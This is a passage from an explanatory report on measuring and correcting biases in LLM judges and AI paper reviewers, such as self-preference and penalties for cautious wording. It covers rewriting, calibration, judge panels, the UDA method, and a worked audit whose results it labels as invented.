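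The same method reduces self-preference without eliminating it. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference score fell from 18.7% to 7.2% after another model rewrote two models' answers in the same style. The remaining preference may come from the content of the answers.

Hedging in research papers is harder to correct by rewriting. Cautious authors will still lose points if the rewriting model keeps every hedge, but deleting the hedges will sometimes change what the authors claim.

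### Adjusting the scores

A regression can estimate how much scores rise with a surface feature, and the evaluator can then subtract that amount. Length-controlled chatbot rankings do this with the pairwise formula given earlier. The adjustment also removes credit for real quality that correlates with the feature, for example when longer papers report more experiments.

Paired rewrites give a safer estimate of how hedging affects scores, because both versions have the same merit. In the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the cautious versions 0.41 points lower than the confident ones, and the cautious versions had 12.8 more hedges per 1,000 words. If hedges caused the whole gap and each counted equally, each extra hedge per 1,000 words would lower the score by 0.41 / 12.8 ≈ 0.032 points. An evaluator could then add about 0.16 points to the score of a paper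 with five more hedges per 1,000 words than usual. But nobody has shown that smaller amounts of hedging lower scores proportionately, and writers who knew the formula could add hedges to raise their scores.

Calibration adjusts the judge's scores to match human ones. The simplest version fits a straight line:

human score ≈ a + c × judge's score

This can correct a judge that is generally too generous, as the regression correction in *Beyond Consensus* does for acceptance rates. It can't correct a preference for wording, because if c is positive, the ranking of the papers stays the same. The formula needs another term:

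human score ≈ a + c × judge's score + d × feature

Here d measures how much the judge undervalues texts with the feature, compared with people. If people also mark down hedging, d corrects only the difference between their penalty and the judge's, and the adjusted scores keep the human bias.

### Using several judges

Averaging ratings works well when judges err in different directions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that some models tended to rate sentences too high and others too low. Averaging three models reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment. The reduction would be about 42% if the errors were completely independent, so the models' errors in this task largely cancelled out.

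Combining judges' scores doesn't cancel errors they all share, such as a penalty for hedging, even with better weights. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a program on human scores to predict which of ten judges would be reliable for a given text, using features such as its length, difficult words and verbs like "could". The program selects the most promising judges for each text and gives more weight to those it predicts will be more reliable. Its scores matched human rankings better than those of single judges or fixed panels. Such a program might learn to avoid a judge that penalises hedging, but only if the pool includes one that doesn't.

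Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment, or UDA, tries to bring judges into agreement without human scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, applied it to Elo ratings, a system from chess that updates a player's rating after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

In the Elo rating system, K controls how much one game changes a player's rating. In UDA, the players are chatbots and each game is a judge's comparison of two answers. For each comparison, a small neural network sets K and replaces the result, normally 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with a value in between. Both depend partly on how closely each answer resembles the judge's own answer to the same question, which can be a sign of self-preference. The researchers trained the network to move each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten judges.

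On 100 new questions, UDA reduced the spread between judges' ratings by 63.4% and raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.651 to 0.812. However, the plain average of the ten judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with human ratings, so UDA is mainly useful to someone who can run only one judge. These correlations are based on ratings of only ten chatbots.

Agreement between judges was a poor guide to accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed even more closely, but their correlation with human judgments fell to 0.510. They also acknowledge that if most judges prefer long answers, UDA may reinforce that preference.

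### Training the judge

Developers can also train a judge on examples that contradict its bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues halved the average gap between reward models' and people's preferences this way. The examples have to cover each bias separately, and users of commercial models usually can't retrain those models.

General training as a judge does not reliably correct these biases. On the sentiment test by Yang, Bao and colleagues, the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B chose the correct answer 86.1% of the time. Skywork's version of the same model, which had further training for evaluation, chose it only 61.4% of the time. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 biases, including sentiment and assertiveness, and found that even a strong specialised reward model was highly susceptible to several of them.

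### Lower scores for critical subjects

None of these studies tested a correction for lower scores on papers about failures, risks or limitations. The closest tests were on sentiment, and they changed the tone of an answer but kept its subject the same.

Some of the corrections are unlikely to work for the aversion to critical content. Rewriting every paper in one style would not change its subject. Adding points to all critical papers would require knowing how much of their lower average score is deserved, which the matched comparison in *LLM-REVal* does not settle. It is also doubtful that a panel of models would help, since all three models in that comparison scored critical papers lower.

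Changing the prompt is an easier correction to try. A venue that values papers about failures could instruct its AI reviewer not to deduct points for the lack of a new method. If the gap between these papers' scores and those of methods papers disappeared, a preference for methods would be a likely cause. The venue would still have to check that the new prompt hadn't raised the scores of weak papers about failures as much as those of strong ones.

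### A worked audit

Suppose a workshop uses an AI reviewer with an acceptance threshold of 6, and the organisers want to know whether cautious wording lowers a paper's score. (The results in this example are invented.) Before collecting scores, they decide that an average shift below 0.2 points would be negligible.

They select 200 past submissions and have a language model write a confident and a cautious version of each. A program checks that the numbers and citations are unchanged and counts the hedges. Language models can help look for altered claims, but their approval isn't enough. In Priest's experiment, two models each caught at least 98% of deliberate changes to the facts. But on ordinary rewrites, one reported a material change in 3.3% and the other in 11.7%, and they seldom flagged the same rewrites.

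The AI reviewer scores each version four times, in separate conversations. It then scores the confident version another four times, to measure how often decisions change when the wording stays the same. The 2,400 reviews would cost about $140 at the 5.8 cents per review that Leysen and colleagues paid. The organisers average each set of four scores and compare the averages.

| Comparison | Average difference | Only the first passes | Only the second passes |
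|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and cautious versions | 0.30 points | 12% | 3% |
| Confident version, first and second set | 0.01 points | 2.5% | 2.5% |

If the differences for individual papers have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard error is 0.5 / √200 ≈ 0.035. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.23 to 0.37 points, above the limit of 0.2. The organisers report a flip rate of 15%, compared with 5% for repeated reviews of the same text, and report the two directions separately.

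Experts then score 60 of the papers. Two experts score each version, and nobody scores both versions of a paper. They rate the confident versions 0.05 points higher on average. Their scores vary so much that the confidence interval runs from −0.20 to 0.30, so this result can't rule out that people penalise caution as much as the AI reviewer does.

In a more informative test, other experts directly compare the altered sentences in the two versions of these 60 papers and find that the cautious version weakens a claim in nine. In the other 51, the AI reviewer still scores the cautious version 0.28 points lower, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.42. Weakened claims therefore don't explain most of the penalty.

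The organisers can now try a correction and repeat the audit on new papers. They should also include versions of the papers with a real flaw, such as a missing control experiment, to check that the reviewer still penalises such flaws. Suppose a new prompt reduces the gap for cautious wording from 0.30 to 0.10 points but also reduces the penalty for the missing experiment from 1.2 to 0.4. Both have fallen by two-thirds, so the prompt has only narrowed the range of scores, and wording matters as much as before relative to a real flaw.
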